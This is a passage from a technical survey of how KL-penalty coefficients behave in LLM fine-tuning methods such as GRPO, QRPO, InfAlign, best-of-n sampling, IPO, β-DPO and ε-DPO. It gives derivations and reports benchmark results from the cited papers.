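| Model and KL placement | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, no KL | 86.2 | 29.4 | 34.2 | 64.3 |
| 4B, KL in the loss | 91.1 | 46.5 | 50.9 | 72.5 |
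| 4B, FRPO | 92.9 | 41.1 | 42.2 | 72.2 |
| 30B, no KL | 91.6 | 53.1 | 27.5 | 66.3 |
| 30B, KL in the loss | 90.2 | 51.3 | 22.0 | 62.9 |
| 30B, FRPO | 96.1 | 63.9 | 45.2 | 77.7 |

Training collapsed on all three models when the KL term was in the reward. FRPO did best on all four benchmarks with the 30B model, but with the 4B model the ordinary KL penalty in the loss beat it on three of the four. Results for the 1.7B model were also mixed.

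The collapse shows that this combination can fail badly, but not that the arcsine objective explains why. The vanishing standard deviation near the optimum or the groups with identical rewards could also have caused it. A run that kept the penalty in the reward and subtracted the group's mean without dividing by its standard deviation could separate these explanations, but Yao and colleagues did not report one. They also list β = 0.01 for FRPO but no coefficient for the other placements, so some of the differences in the table may come from the strength of the penalty.

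### Fixed points in a trained model

The fixed-point calculations assume an unrestricted policy and exact averages. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, tested whether a real network reaches the policy that such calculations predict. They had a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model answer four-option prompts with a single letter, so they could read the whole policy from the model's output probabilities. The options had rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Each response also earned a bonus equal to the fraction of the other responses in its group that chose a different letter.

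The bonus keeps the policy from putting all its probability on the best option, as a KL penalty would. After 500 training steps, Gao and colleagues compared the probability of the best option with its predicted value:

| Group size | Predicted without division | Predicted with division | Measured with division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.686 | 0.695 |
| 8 | 0.792 | 0.713 | 0.717 |

The trained policies were within 0.01 of the predictions. This supports using fixed points to predict the outcome of standardized GRPO, at least on a task with four possible answers. The result does not test the coefficient βσ(x), because these runs had no KL penalty. The bonus is part of the reward, so the division rescales it too, as it would rescale a KL term in the reward.

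Dividing by the standard deviation moved these fixed points only because small groups for the same prompt have different standard deviations, depending on which answers they happen to contain. The same effect would probably apply to a KL penalty in the reward, so the stationary point with that penalty may be the standard RLHF optimum only when groups are large.

Gao and colleagues also prove that clipping does not move fixed points. At a fixed point, the update leaves the policy unchanged, so every probability ratio is 1 and there is nothing to clip. The argument still holds with a KL penalty in the loss, so it helps fill a gap in Mroueh's analysis, which covered GRPO without clipping.

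### Current recipes

Many recent recipes leave out the KL penalty, the division by the standard deviation, or both. Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant, subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide. According to Gao and colleagues, DARLING, a method for increasing the diversity of responses, does the same. If such a recipe keeps an exact KL penalty, the effective coefficient is βG/(G − 1) on every prompt, or about 1.14β for groups of eight.

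DAPO, another 2025 recipe for reasoning models, drops the KL penalty to improve performance. Liu and colleagues contrast it with ProRL, which penalizes half the squared log-ratio and periodically replaces the reference policy with a newer one. They credit the penalty with keeping ProRL's long training runs stable. After each replacement, the penalty measures divergence from the new reference, so β no longer limits the total distance from the original model.

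According to Lambert, GLM-5's developers removed the reference penalty in 2026 to speed up learning. For TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to 0. Open-instruct, an open-source training codebase, still applies a penalty in the loss, with β = 0.05.

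Lambert explains that the main concern in training agents is now drift between the model being trained and the one that generated its samples. Long tasks and delayed updates can cause this drift. Newer recipes therefore skip updates on tokens where the two models differ too much. This limits each update but does not set a fixed distance from the original model.

### What remains when β is zero

Without a KL penalty, the reward scale has no effective KL coefficient to change. The best unrestricted policy gives only the highest-reward responses, whether or not GRPO divides by σ(x).

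Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards still matters when prompts share a network. For 0-or-1 rewards, GRPO maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p over prompts, where p is the success rate on a prompt, instead of the average of p. If the network cannot solve every problem, the two objectives may lead to different trade-offs between prompts.

Reward scale also affects how far the policy has moved when training stops. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang et al., 2026) interprets GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards as a step size that adapts to each prompt. Suppose each round tilts the current policy by exp(A/10), where A is the advantage in a large group. On a problem with an initial success rate of 0.1, ten rounds raise the rate to 0.55 with the division and 0.23 without it. These results match KL coefficients of 0.42 and 1, respectively, relative to the starting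 policy. As with target policy optimization, further rounds would lower both coefficients.

Actual gradient updates do not tilt the policy in exactly this way, and the divergence need not keep growing. Lambert describes a GRPO run with β = 0 in which a 7-billion-parameter model's divergence from the reference rose at first and then fluctuated while the reward continued to increase.

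## Replacing rewards with ranks or bounded scores

Dividing rewards by their standard deviation gives every prompt the same reward spread, but the shape of the reward distribution differs, so the KL divergence still varies between prompts. Replacing each reward with its rank among the reference policy's responses makes the shape the same too. If no responses tie, the optimal policy then has the same KL divergence on every prompt. However, ranking discards information about how much better one response is than another. Other methods only limit how large a reward can get, so some differences between prompts remain.

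### A uniform reward on every prompt

The quantile reward of a response is the fraction of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that it beats or ties:

u(x,y) = P( r(x,y′) ≤ r(x,y) ), where y′ is a random response from π_ref.

Suppose that rewards are continuous, so that ties never happen. A reference response has a quantile reward below 0.3 exactly when it is among the lowest-scoring 30%, which happens 30% of the time. The same argument works for any other fraction, so u is uniform on [0,1] under the reference policy, whatever the original rewards looked like. The partition function is therefore

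Z = ∫₀¹ exp(u/β) du = β( exp(1/β) − 1 )

on every prompt.

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, build a training method, QRPO, on this formula. DPO and value-based calibration compare two responses so that the unknown Z(x) cancels. QRPO knows Z, so it can train on one response at a time, with the loss

[ u(x,y) − β log Z − β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) ]².

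Estimating Z(x) for the original rewards would be infeasible at typical values of β. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that it would take about e^100 samples per prompt for Gaussian rewards with a standard deviation of 1 and β = 0.1.

For evenly spread rewards, the formula given earlier puts the optimal policy's divergence at 1.30 nats when β = 0.1. With quantile rewards, that is the divergence on every prompt. The table adds other coefficients, along with the average quantile reward and the share of reference responses that become more likely:

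| β | Average quantile reward | KL divergence (nats) | Responses that become more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.04 | top 46% |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.30 | top 23% |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 3.6 | top 5% |
| 0.0003 | 0.9997 | 7.1 | top 0.2% |

A given β therefore has the same meaning for every prompt and every reward model.

### QRPO's experiments

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with three other methods that train on a fixed set of responses. One was DPO. Another, SimPO, is a variant of DPO that drops the reference policy and divides log-probabilities by response length. The third, REBEL, fits the difference between two log-ratios to the difference between two rewards. They trained 225 models with each method, using versions of Llama 8B and Mistral 7B and two chat datasets, Magpie-Air and UltraFeedback. They also trained Llama to solve LeetCode programming problems, with the fraction of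 tests passed as the reward. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and the average LeetCode pass rate, all in percent:

| Method | Llama, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Mistral, UltraFeedback | Llama, LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.1 | 18.1 | 27.6 | 27.2 | 20.9 |
| DPO | 47.7 | 39.4 | 42.1 | 38.8 | 30.2 |
| SimPO | 49.2 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 38.8 | 22.3 |
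| REBEL | 46.3 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.5 | 26.1 |
| QRPO | 50.6 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 38.8 | 32.7 |

QRPO came first or tied for first in every column. The comparison with REBEL is the most relevant here because REBEL uses the value-based calibration loss without dividing by σ(x), so it targets the standard RLHF optimum with a single β. QRPO beat REBEL by 4 to 10 points, but it also trains on single responses instead of pairs, which could explain some or all of the difference. Training REBEL on quantile rewards would separate the two effects.

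The trained models' divergences were also probably far from equal across prompts. QRPO used three reference responses per prompt on UltraFeedback and only one on Magpie-Air, where the estimated quantile reward could therefore only be 0 or 1. The best chat results came from β = 0.0003, where the target raises the probability of only the top 0.2% of responses, and a few reference responses cannot identify those. Matrenok and colleagues think such small coefficients succeed because the network generalizes, and warn that the same setting could damage a model meant for many tasks. When they used β = 0.1 and trained on responses from the reference policy itself, performance improved steadily as they added reference responses.

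### InfAlign's calibration step

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses almost the same transformation, called calibration. The only difference is that a tie counts as half a win. A policy's average calibrated reward is then its win rate against the reference policy, so the optimal policy gives the best trade-off between win rate and KL divergence. Applying any strictly increasing function to the reward leaves the calibrated reward unchanged, so offsets, scales and nonlinear conversions such as the one in Llama 2 have no effect.

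To show why calibration might be needed, Balashankar and colleagues used a helpfulness reward model to score 100 reference responses to each of ten prompts, then plotted each response's score against its rank. On most prompts the points were far from the line that a uniform reward would give, and the size of the deviation varied across prompts.

They then trained a PaLM-2 model with PPO on either the raw or the calibrated rewards, estimating each prompt's ranks from 100 reference responses. They used a larger reward model to judge the results. At the same average divergence, calibration gave higher win rates on helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues than raw rewards or the other methods they tried. On Reddit summaries, calibration did about as well as the best of those methods.

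This tests rescaling rewards within prompts more directly than the experiments with QRPO or value-based calibration do, because the two PPO runs used the same algorithm and reward model. It still does not isolate the effect of the per-prompt coefficient, since calibration changes the shape of the rewards as well as their scale. GRPO, which standardizes rewards without changing their shape, had a similar trade-off between win rate and divergence, so the change of scale may matter more. Measuring by win rate also favors calibration, because win rate, like the calibrated reward, counts a narrow win on a trivial prompt as much as a decisive win on an important one.

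If developers plan to sample several responses and return the best one, InfAlign applies a further function to the calibrated reward u, such as exp(10u) for the best of four. The function is the same for every prompt, so the optimal KL divergence remains equal across prompts.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling needs no training and depends only on ranks, since it simply returns the highest-scoring of n reference responses.

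For a response with quantile reward u to be the output, the other n − 1 responses must all score lower, which has probability u^(n−1). Any of the n samples could be the winner, so without ties the output distribution is

π_ref(y|x) × n u^(n−1).

Writing u^(n−1) as exp( (n − 1) log u ) shows that this is an exponential tilt with log u as the reward, β = 1/(n − 1) and Z = 1/n. The average of log u over the outputs is −1/n, so

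KL = log n + (n − 1)(−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Best-of-n sampling with n = 9 has a KL divergence of 1.308 nats from the reference policy, and its output beats a random reference response 90% of the time. The quantile tilt at β = 0.1 has the same win rate at 1.303 nats, the lowest divergence possible for that win rate. Drawing nine samples per answer and keeping the best therefore has almost the same effect as training to QRPO's optimum at that β.

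Matrenok and colleagues describe QRPO's optimum as close to best-of-n with n = 1/β + 1, which would be 11 here. That relation is exact for the log-quantile reward. For the plain quantile reward, n = 1/β − 1 matches the win rate better, although the difference hardly matters when β is small. In their preliminary experiments, training on log u worked slightly worse than training on u.

A fixed number of samples can match only certain values of β. Khalaf and colleagues match the other values by making the number of samples random, setting it to one plus a Poisson draw. At the same average quantile reward, the resulting divergence is at most 0.007 nats larger than that of the quantile tilt.

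When responses can tie, log n − (n − 1)/n is only an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference policy, as Mroueh proves under broad conditions. On a problem with a verifiable reward, best-of-9 diverges from the reference policy by 0.68 nats if that policy succeeds half the time and by 0.11 nats if it succeeds 1% of the time.

Ranks also don't protect against a reward model that orders responses wrongly. Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 responses to one prompt and reversed the relationship between measured and true reward among the highest-scoring ones. When they reversed it for only the top 5%, a softer selection rule gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from around n = 50. At n = 50, 92% of best-of-n outputs come from that top 5%.

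### Preference probabilities instead of log-odds

Ranks bound the reward by discarding the strength of each preference. Identity preference optimization (IPO), the bounded alternative that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed, keeps some of that information. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) presents it as one case of a general objective,

E[ Ψ( p(y ≻ y′|x) ) ] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

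where p(y ≻ y′|x) is the probability that annotators prefer y to y′. The response y comes from the policy in training, and y′ comes from a fixed comparison policy μ. If Ψ is the log-odds function and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the average of Ψ over y′ is r(x,y) minus a constant for the prompt. This gives the standard RLHF objective, because the constant is an offset.

IPO leaves the probability as it is, with Ψ(p) = p. A response's reward is then its average probability of winning,

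s(x,y) = E_μ[ p(y ≻ y′|x) ].

The score s doesn't depend on the policy being trained, so the single-prompt solution applies and the optimum is proportional to π_ref exp(s/β), as *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains.

Take a prompt with two responses that are equally likely under both π_ref and μ, and suppose that a fraction p of annotators prefer the first. Each response faces itself half the time, which counts as a probability of one half. The two rewards are 1/4 + p/2 and 3/4 − p/2, so the gap between them is p − 1/2. For weak preferences, IPO at β = 0.25 behaves like standard RLHF at β = 1, but the two separate as agreement increases:

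| Agreement | Log-odds gap | IPO gap | Better response, RLHF at β = 1 | Better response, IPO at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 0.49 | 0.12 | 62% | 62% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.25 | 75% | 73% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.40 | 90% | 83% |
| 98.2% | 4.00 | 0.48 | 98% | 87% |
| 100% | infinite | 0.50 | 100% | 88% |

IPO's penalty still constrains the policy when preferences are unanimous, unlike the penalty in standard RLHF. Raising β from 0.25 to 1 lowers the better response's probability from 88% to 62%, and raising it further brings the policy as close to the reference as developers want. On any prompt, IPO can shift the log-odds between two responses by at most 1/β.

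Bounding the reward reduces the differences in the effective coefficient between prompts but doesn't remove them. IPO's gap is about four times as large at 98.2% agreement as at 62%, while the log-odds gap is about eight times as large.

In practice, IPO trains on labeled pairs. For a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r, its loss is

[ log( π(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_c|x) ) − log( π(y_r|x)/π_ref(y_r|x) ) − 1/(2β) ]².

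*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) describes this as regression toward a constant margin over the reference policy. If a fraction p of a pair's labels favor the first response, the best-fitting margin is p/(2β) − (1 − p)/(2β) = (p − 1/2)/β, as in the derivation above. If each pair has only one label and the network memorizes it, every margin is 1/(2β), which is finite but no longer reflects how strongly people prefer one response over the other.

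*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that the loss controls only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. Both probabilities could move far from the reference without changing the loss, so the KL penalty can still fail in practice. QRPO avoids this on its training responses because it sets a target for each response separately.

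The comparison policy μ also matters, and *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) keeps it as a separate variable in the objective. If μ produces only terrible answers, every reasonable response wins almost every comparison. Their rewards are all close to 1, so training only weakly favors the best of them.

*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) takes the reference policy as μ. With that choice, IPO's reward becomes InfAlign's calibrated reward if a single judge always prefers the response with the higher score. Calibration is therefore equivalent to rounding each preference probability in IPO to 0, 1/2 or 1, so a 55% majority counts the same as a 99% majority.

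### Limiting the reward of good responses

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, keep the Bradley–Terry rewards but limit the benefit of improving responses that are already good. For each prompt they choose a reference reward r₀(x) and call a response good if annotators would prefer it to a response with that reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this has probability 1/(1 + e^(−(r − r₀))). They want the policy to be proportional to π_ref times this probability raised to the power 1/β, so the reward they need is its logarithm:

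v(x,y) = −log( 1 + e^(−(r(x,y) − r₀(x))) ).

When r is far below r₀, the transformed reward is close to r − r₀, so improving a poor response raises the transformed reward by almost as much as it raises r. Above r₀, the transformed reward levels off toward zero. A response at r₀ has a transformed reward of −0.69, so improving it further can add at most 0.69.

Suppose annotators would prefer one response to the reference level 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. At β = 1, standard RLHF multiplies the odds of the second response against the first by about 10, while the transformed reward multiplies them by 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell two such responses apart.

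An offset is no longer harmless here, because it would determine which part of the curve a prompt's rewards fall on, so the transformation has to subtract a prompt-specific r₀(x). For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues used an estimate of the 85th percentile of the reference policy's rewards on each prompt. For harmlessness, they used the reward of stock refusals such as "I can't answer that". Applying the log-sigmoid function without subtracting r₀(x) made the results worse, while subtracting r₀(x) without the function made no difference, as expected from the theory of offsets.

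A small PaLM-2 model trained with PPO on dialogues had higher win rates with the transformed rewards than with the raw ones at every level of KL divergence tested. Among models with about the same divergence, the transformation led to fewer very high and very low rewards. The model also relied less on shortcuts such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to see a professional. For helpfulness, covering similar divergences required KL coefficients of 0.02 to 0.14 with the transformed rewards, compared with 0.09 to 0.29 with the raw ones.

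But the transformation does not give prompts equal spreads. If two prompts have Gaussian rewards with standard deviations of 0.25 and 2, and r₀ is at the 85th percentile of each, the transformed rewards have standard deviations of about 0.14 and 1.6. The ratio between them rises from 8 to about 11. This happens because all the rewards on the narrower prompt lie near r₀, where the curve's slope is roughly one half, while most of those on the wider prompt lie well below r₀, where the slope is close to 1. At large β, the divergences would therefore differ even more than with raw rewards. At small β, the cap limits how far the wider prompt's upper tail can shift the policy.

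### Ties under 0-or-1 rewards

Quantile rewards have the same distribution on every prompt only if ties are rare. With a verifiable reward, nearly every comparison is either a tie or between a correct and an incorrect response, and how ties are handled determines the effective KL coefficient.

Let p be the reference policy's success rate. Under QRPO's definition, a tie counts as a full win. A correct response then has a quantile reward of 1 and an incorrect one has 1 − p, so the gap is p. InfAlign counts ties as half, which gives rewards of 1 − p/2 and (1 − p)/2 and a gap of exactly 1/2. If ties counted for nothing, the gap would be 1 − p. The table shows the optimal success rate at β = 0.1:

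| Value of a tie | Gap | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full win | p | 0.011 | 0.993 | over 0.9999 |
| Half a win | 1/2 | 0.60 | 0.993 | 0.9999 |
| Nothing | 1 − p | 0.995 | 0.993 | 0.991 |

How ties are counted determines whether the policy almost never or almost always solves the hardest problem. Counting a tie as half a win is equivalent to using the original reward with 2β on every prompt, so calibration doesn't change how prompts compare. Counting it as a full win makes the effective coefficient β/p, which penalizes movement from the reference policy most on hard problems. Dividing the reward by its standard deviation under the reference policy would instead give hard problems a low coefficient.

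Matrenok and colleagues focus on continuous rewards and derive a separate partition function for rewards that take only a few values. They treat the LeetCode reward as continuous, although many programs will tie on a problem where most pass either every test or none.

### Estimating ranks from samples

With K reference responses, the estimate of a quantile reward u has a standard deviation of √(u(1 − u)/K). For a response at the 90th percentile, this is 0.03 with 100 samples and 0.09 with 10. Dividing by β = 0.1 gives typical errors of 0.3 and 0.9 in the target's log-odds. At β = 0.01, even 100 samples leave an error of 3. InfAlign's theoretical guarantee is that, with 100 samples, the estimated quantiles of all responses to a prompt are simultaneously within 0.14 of their true values with 95% probability.

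Any response that beats all K reference samples has an estimated quantile reward of 1, so the method cannot distinguish between such responses. The problem is worse when the training responses come from a stronger model, since most of them may outrank everything the reference policy produced, and it grows as the policy improves. Matrenok and colleagues suggest periodically replacing the reference policy with the latest one and recomputing the ranks. Without ties, the optimal divergence from the original policy would still be equal across prompts after several rounds, because each round depends only on ranks.

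A high rank is also weak evidence that a response is good if the reference policy is poor. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) bounds how far best-of-n's true reward falls short of the best available. The bound depends on the reward model's error and on how much probability the reference policy gives to high-reward responses.

### The loss of magnitudes

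Suppose only 5% of the reference policy's answers to a medical question recommend a safe dose, and the reward model scores these far above the rest. With quantile rewards and β = 0.1, the optimal policy still recommends an unsafe dose 61% of the time. Increasing the reward for safe answers would not change this, because they already occupy the top 5% of the ranking. With raw rewards, a large enough gap would make unsafe answers arbitrarily rare at any β.

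On another prompt, every answer might be a good recipe, with scores that differ only because of punctuation. The policy moves 1.30 nats there too. Standardization also treats these two prompts alike, but it preserves the relative sizes of the gaps within a prompt. On the medical question, it would keep the large gap between safe and unsafe answers and the small gaps among the safe ones, whereas ranks space all the answers evenly.

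With QRPO, developers can put magnitudes back, because it can apply any function to the quantile reward as long as the partition function stays finite. Applying the inverse of the standard Gaussian distribution function to the uniform rewards and multiplying by σ makes them Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Developers could choose a larger σ for the medical question than for the recipe, but how large it should be can't be determined from the ranks.

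## Setting the KL coefficient separately for each prompt or comparison

Some training methods deliberately vary the KL coefficient, usually for each pair of responses in a preference dataset. β-DPO strengthens the penalty when the reward gap between the two responses is large, while ε-DPO and adaptive preference scaling tend to weaken it. All three have outperformed ordinary DPO in published experiments, so those results don't show whether the penalty should be stronger or weaker when the gap is large.

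### Two effects of β in DPO

In DPO, β affects both where training ends and how fast it gets there. Let Δ be the log-ratio gap on a pair, meaning how far the policy has shifted the log-odds of the chosen response against the rejected one, relative to the reference policy. The loss is −log σ(βΔ). If a fraction p of many labels favor one response, the average loss is smallest at

Δ = log( p/(1 − p) )/β.

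Doubling β for one pair therefore halves its target shift, as it would in RLHF.

But a higher β also strengthens the early gradient. The gradient that increases Δ, the shift in log-odds, has size β/(1 + e^(βΔ)), which is β/2 at the start of training. It is larger with β = 0.2 than with β = 0.1 until Δ reaches 8.8, and smaller after that. Raising β on a pair can thus increase the shift if training stops early and reduce it if training continues.

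Setting a coefficient for each pair can also differ from setting one for each prompt. The two are equivalent if the prompt appears in only one pair, but with three responses, the pairs' coefficients can conflict. Suppose the rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and β is 1 for each pair of neighboring responses and 2 for the pair of best and worst. Dividing each reward difference by its β gives a target shift of 1 for all three pairs. No policy can match all three targets, because the shift between the best and worst responses must equal the sum of the two neighboring shifts, which is 2.

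### β-DPO

In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) first trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on two versions of the HH-RLHF pairs. The responses in the original pairs are often close in quality. In the altered pairs, another model's output replaced the rejected response, which widened the gap. When the model was trained on the original pairs, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut its win rate from 42% to 33%, but a higher β helped when it was trained on the altered ones. They concluded that pairs with a large gap carry little information and that the policy should learn from them cautiously.

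Their signal is the implicit reward gap M = β₀Δ, measured with the policy in training. The simplest version of their rule gives pair i the coefficient

β_i = β₀ [ 1 + α(M_i − M₀) ],

where β₀ is usually 0.1, M₀ is a running average of the gaps, and α is between 0 and 1.

With α = 1 and M₀ = 1, this rule reduces to β_i = β₀M_i. If the Bradley–Terry gap is g, the loss is smallest when β_iΔ = g, which gives M_i² = g. The target then shifts by √g/β₀, instead of the g/β₀ that a fixed β₀ would give. The narrow and wide prompts from earlier, with gaps of 0.5 and 4, would have coefficients of 0.71β₀ and 2β₀. The rule is a weaker form of the standardization in value-based calibration, under which the two coefficients would differ by a factor of 8 instead of 2.8.

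When 40% of the training pairs were altered, the per-pair rule had a win rate of 17%, compared with 29% for ordinary DPO. Wu and colleagues attribute this to outliers, which give some pairs extreme coefficients. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, adds that the linear rule can make β negative. With α = 1, this happens when a pair's gap is more than 1 below the average, and the loss then trains the policy toward the rejected response.

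β-DPO itself uses one coefficient for each batch, based on the batch's average gap, and this raised the win rate to 35% in the same test. The method also filters the data, drawing 80% of each batch with a preference for pairs whose gap is near the average. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the original data, the win rate was 51.5% for DPO, 55.2% with the changing β alone, 53.4% with filtering alone and 57.1% with both.

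These gains provide little evidence about per-prompt coefficients. In a batch of 64 pairs, a pair's own gap has only 1/64 of the effect on its β that it would have under the per-pair rule. The rest of the adjustment to β depends on which other pairs happen to be in the batch.

Rho instead multiplies each pair's loss by a weight based on the gap between the scores a separate reward model gives the two responses. The weight changes how fast training moves and how much the pair influences shared parameters when pairs conflict. Unlike a change in β, it does not move the point where the pair's average loss is smallest.

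### ε-DPO

*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) adjusts β for each pair by estimating whether a slightly different value would have separated the two responses better. The method, ε-DPO, compares the log-odds of the chosen response against the rejected one at β/(1 + ε), β and β/(1 − ε). The pair gets the lowest of these coefficients if the log-odds fall steadily as the coefficient rises, the highest if they rise steadily, and β otherwise.

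Training a model at each coefficient would be far too expensive, so ε-DPO estimates the other two policies from the closed-form solution. Dividing β by λ multiplies the exponent of the tilt by λ, so the optimum for β/λ is proportional to

π_ref^(1−λ) π_β^λ,

where π_β is the optimum for β. ε-DPO treats the current policy as π_β and applies this formula one token at a time. To estimate the policy for β/(1 + ε), it takes (1 + ε) times the policy's logits, the raw scores that a network gives to each possible next token, and subtracts ε times the reference policy's logits. DPO already runs both networks on every pair, so the test needs no further passes through either.

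Working token by token matters more than it may seem. Applied to whole responses, the formula would change the log-odds by exactly λΔ, which always moves steadily with λ, so the test would only check whether Δ is positive. With separate tokens, the probabilities must sum to 1 at every position, and this adds a correction. For small ε, the pair gets the lower coefficient when

Δ > K(y_c) − K(y_r),

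where y_c and y_r are the chosen and rejected responses, and K(y) adds up the KL divergences between the policy's and the reference policy's next-token distributions along response y. The shift toward the chosen response must exceed the difference in how far the policy has generally drifted along the two responses.

After each update, the average coefficient in the batch becomes the new baseline β. The coefficients of pairs in the same batch can therefore differ by at most a factor of (1 + ε)/(1 − ε), or about 2% if ε = 0.01. The baseline can move much further over many updates. If every pair got the lower coefficient for 100 updates, β would fall by 63%.

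Lee and colleagues tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. TR-DPO, one of the methods they compare it with, periodically updates the reference policy. The numbers are win rates in percent:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 26.0 | 25.3 | 22.3 |
| DPO | 40.3 | 37.9 | 32.6 |
| β-DPO | 43.4 | 38.2 | not reported |
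| TR-DPO, gradual updates | 43.5 | 46.8 | 34.7 |
| ε-DPO | 46.4 | 44.9 | 36.7 |

The results for the competing methods come from earlier papers, so differences in training setup may account for part of the gap. On a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, ε-DPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 35.6%, compared with 26.8% for DPO. But on Arena-Hard it scored only 0.9 points higher than DPO and remained below SimPO.

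None of these comparisons separates the effect of the small differences in β between pairs from the effect of the drift in the shared β. A run that applied the same average β to every pair at each training step would separate them.

The pairs on which the test favors a higher β have smaller implicit reward gaps on average, so ε-DPO adjusts β in the opposite direction to β-DPO. Lee and colleagues argue that this strengthens the training signal from confusing pairs, because a higher β increases the gradient. However, the closed-form solution implies that a higher β also keeps the policy closer to the reference on those pairs. The gradient effect dominates early in training, and the pull toward the reference dominates late.

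### Adaptive preference scaling

Hong and colleagues give each pair its own factor τ between the reward gap and the log-odds of a preference. For a pair with reward gap g between the chosen and rejected responses, the loss is

−τ log σ(g/τ) + ρτ.

Training minimizes it over both the reward model and τ, which must stay between τ₀ and τ_max. The constant ρ is above −log 2.

Suppose a fraction p of labels favor one response. For any fixed τ, the average loss is smallest at

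g = τ log( p/(1 − p) ).

Substituting this back leaves τ[H(p) + ρ], where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the entropy of the labels. This is a straight line in τ, so the best τ is at one of its limits: τ₀ if the labels are so divided that H(p) exceeds −ρ, and τ_max if they mostly agree. Hong and colleagues used τ₀ = 0.1 in all their experiments and plot the loss with τ_max = 5. If we also choose ρ = −0.5, the switch comes at 80% agreement:

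| Agreement | Bradley–Terry gap | Gap with adaptive scaling | Effective KL coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 0.49 | 0.05 | 10β |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.11 | 10β |
| 90% | 2.20 | 11.0 | 0.2β |
| 98.2% | 4.00 | 20.0 | 0.2β |

The last column gives the coefficient in Bradley–Terry units, where it equals β/τ. Adaptive scaling increases the ratio of the wide prompt's gap to the narrow prompt's from about 8 to about 400.

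Since p is unknown when each pair has a single label, τ depends in practice on the gap the reward model has already learned. For a fixed positive gap g and ρ = −0.5, the best τ is g/1.39 if that is within the limits. The loss then keeps pushing the gap upward with a constant strength of 0.2, compared with 0.018 under the Bradley–Terry loss at a gap of 4. Adaptive scaling therefore makes it easier for one mistaken label to produce a large gap.

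The method has a DPO version, in which Δ replaces g and 1/τ serves as β. Clear pairs have a high τ and therefore a low KL coefficient. Because the loss multiplies the logarithm by τ, the initial push is 1/2 on every pair. This removes the conflict between early and late training that complicates ε-DPO.

In simulated robot tasks, where Hong and colleagues knew the true reward, the learned factors increased with the true reward difference. The best policies trained with these factors received 6% to 28% more reward than those trained with the standard loss. On Reddit summaries, the factors increased with the annotators' stated confidence, and the DPO version of the method had a higher win rate than DPO when Claude 2 judged the summaries. A variant that replaces the upper limit with a quadratic penalty on τ won 56.0% of comparisons on dialogues, compared with 53.4% for DPO.

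*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) also trains for larger gaps on stronger preferences, but it adds a margin to the loss instead of rescaling the gap. Its data include judgments of which of two preferences is stronger, and training requires the stronger one to have at least as large a gap. These judgments add information about strength that ordinary comparisons lack, but a judge might still mistake an obvious difference for an important one.

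### Multipliers that depend on the response

In *GuirlVG*, Kang, Lei and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a model to find the button or menu item in a screenshot that an instruction describes. A response earns up to 1 point for format and 1 point for a correct location. They multiplied each response's KL penalty by its reward divided by 2, the maximum reward, reasoning that training is most likely to over-optimize high-reward responses.

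With β = 0.0001, this factor raised accuracy on the ScreenSpot benchmark from 85.6% to 87.4%. However, accuracy was 84.7% with no penalty and 77.5% with the factor and β = 0.000001. A penalty that small should have almost no effect, so results may vary between runs by much more than the 1.8-point gain.

The factor is not a per-prompt coefficient, because it differs between responses to the same prompt. Call it α(y), leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and suppose that training follows the exact gradient of the average of GRPO's usual estimator, weighted by α(y). At the optimum, every response with positive probability satisfies

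r(y) − β α(y) log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) = ν,

where ν is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the policy gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp( (r(y) − ν)/(β α(y)) ).

If α were constant across responses, the factor containing ν would equal 1/Z(x) for every response, and the policy would be the usual exponential tilt with coefficient βα. When α varies, that factor depends on the response, so the closed form no longer applies.

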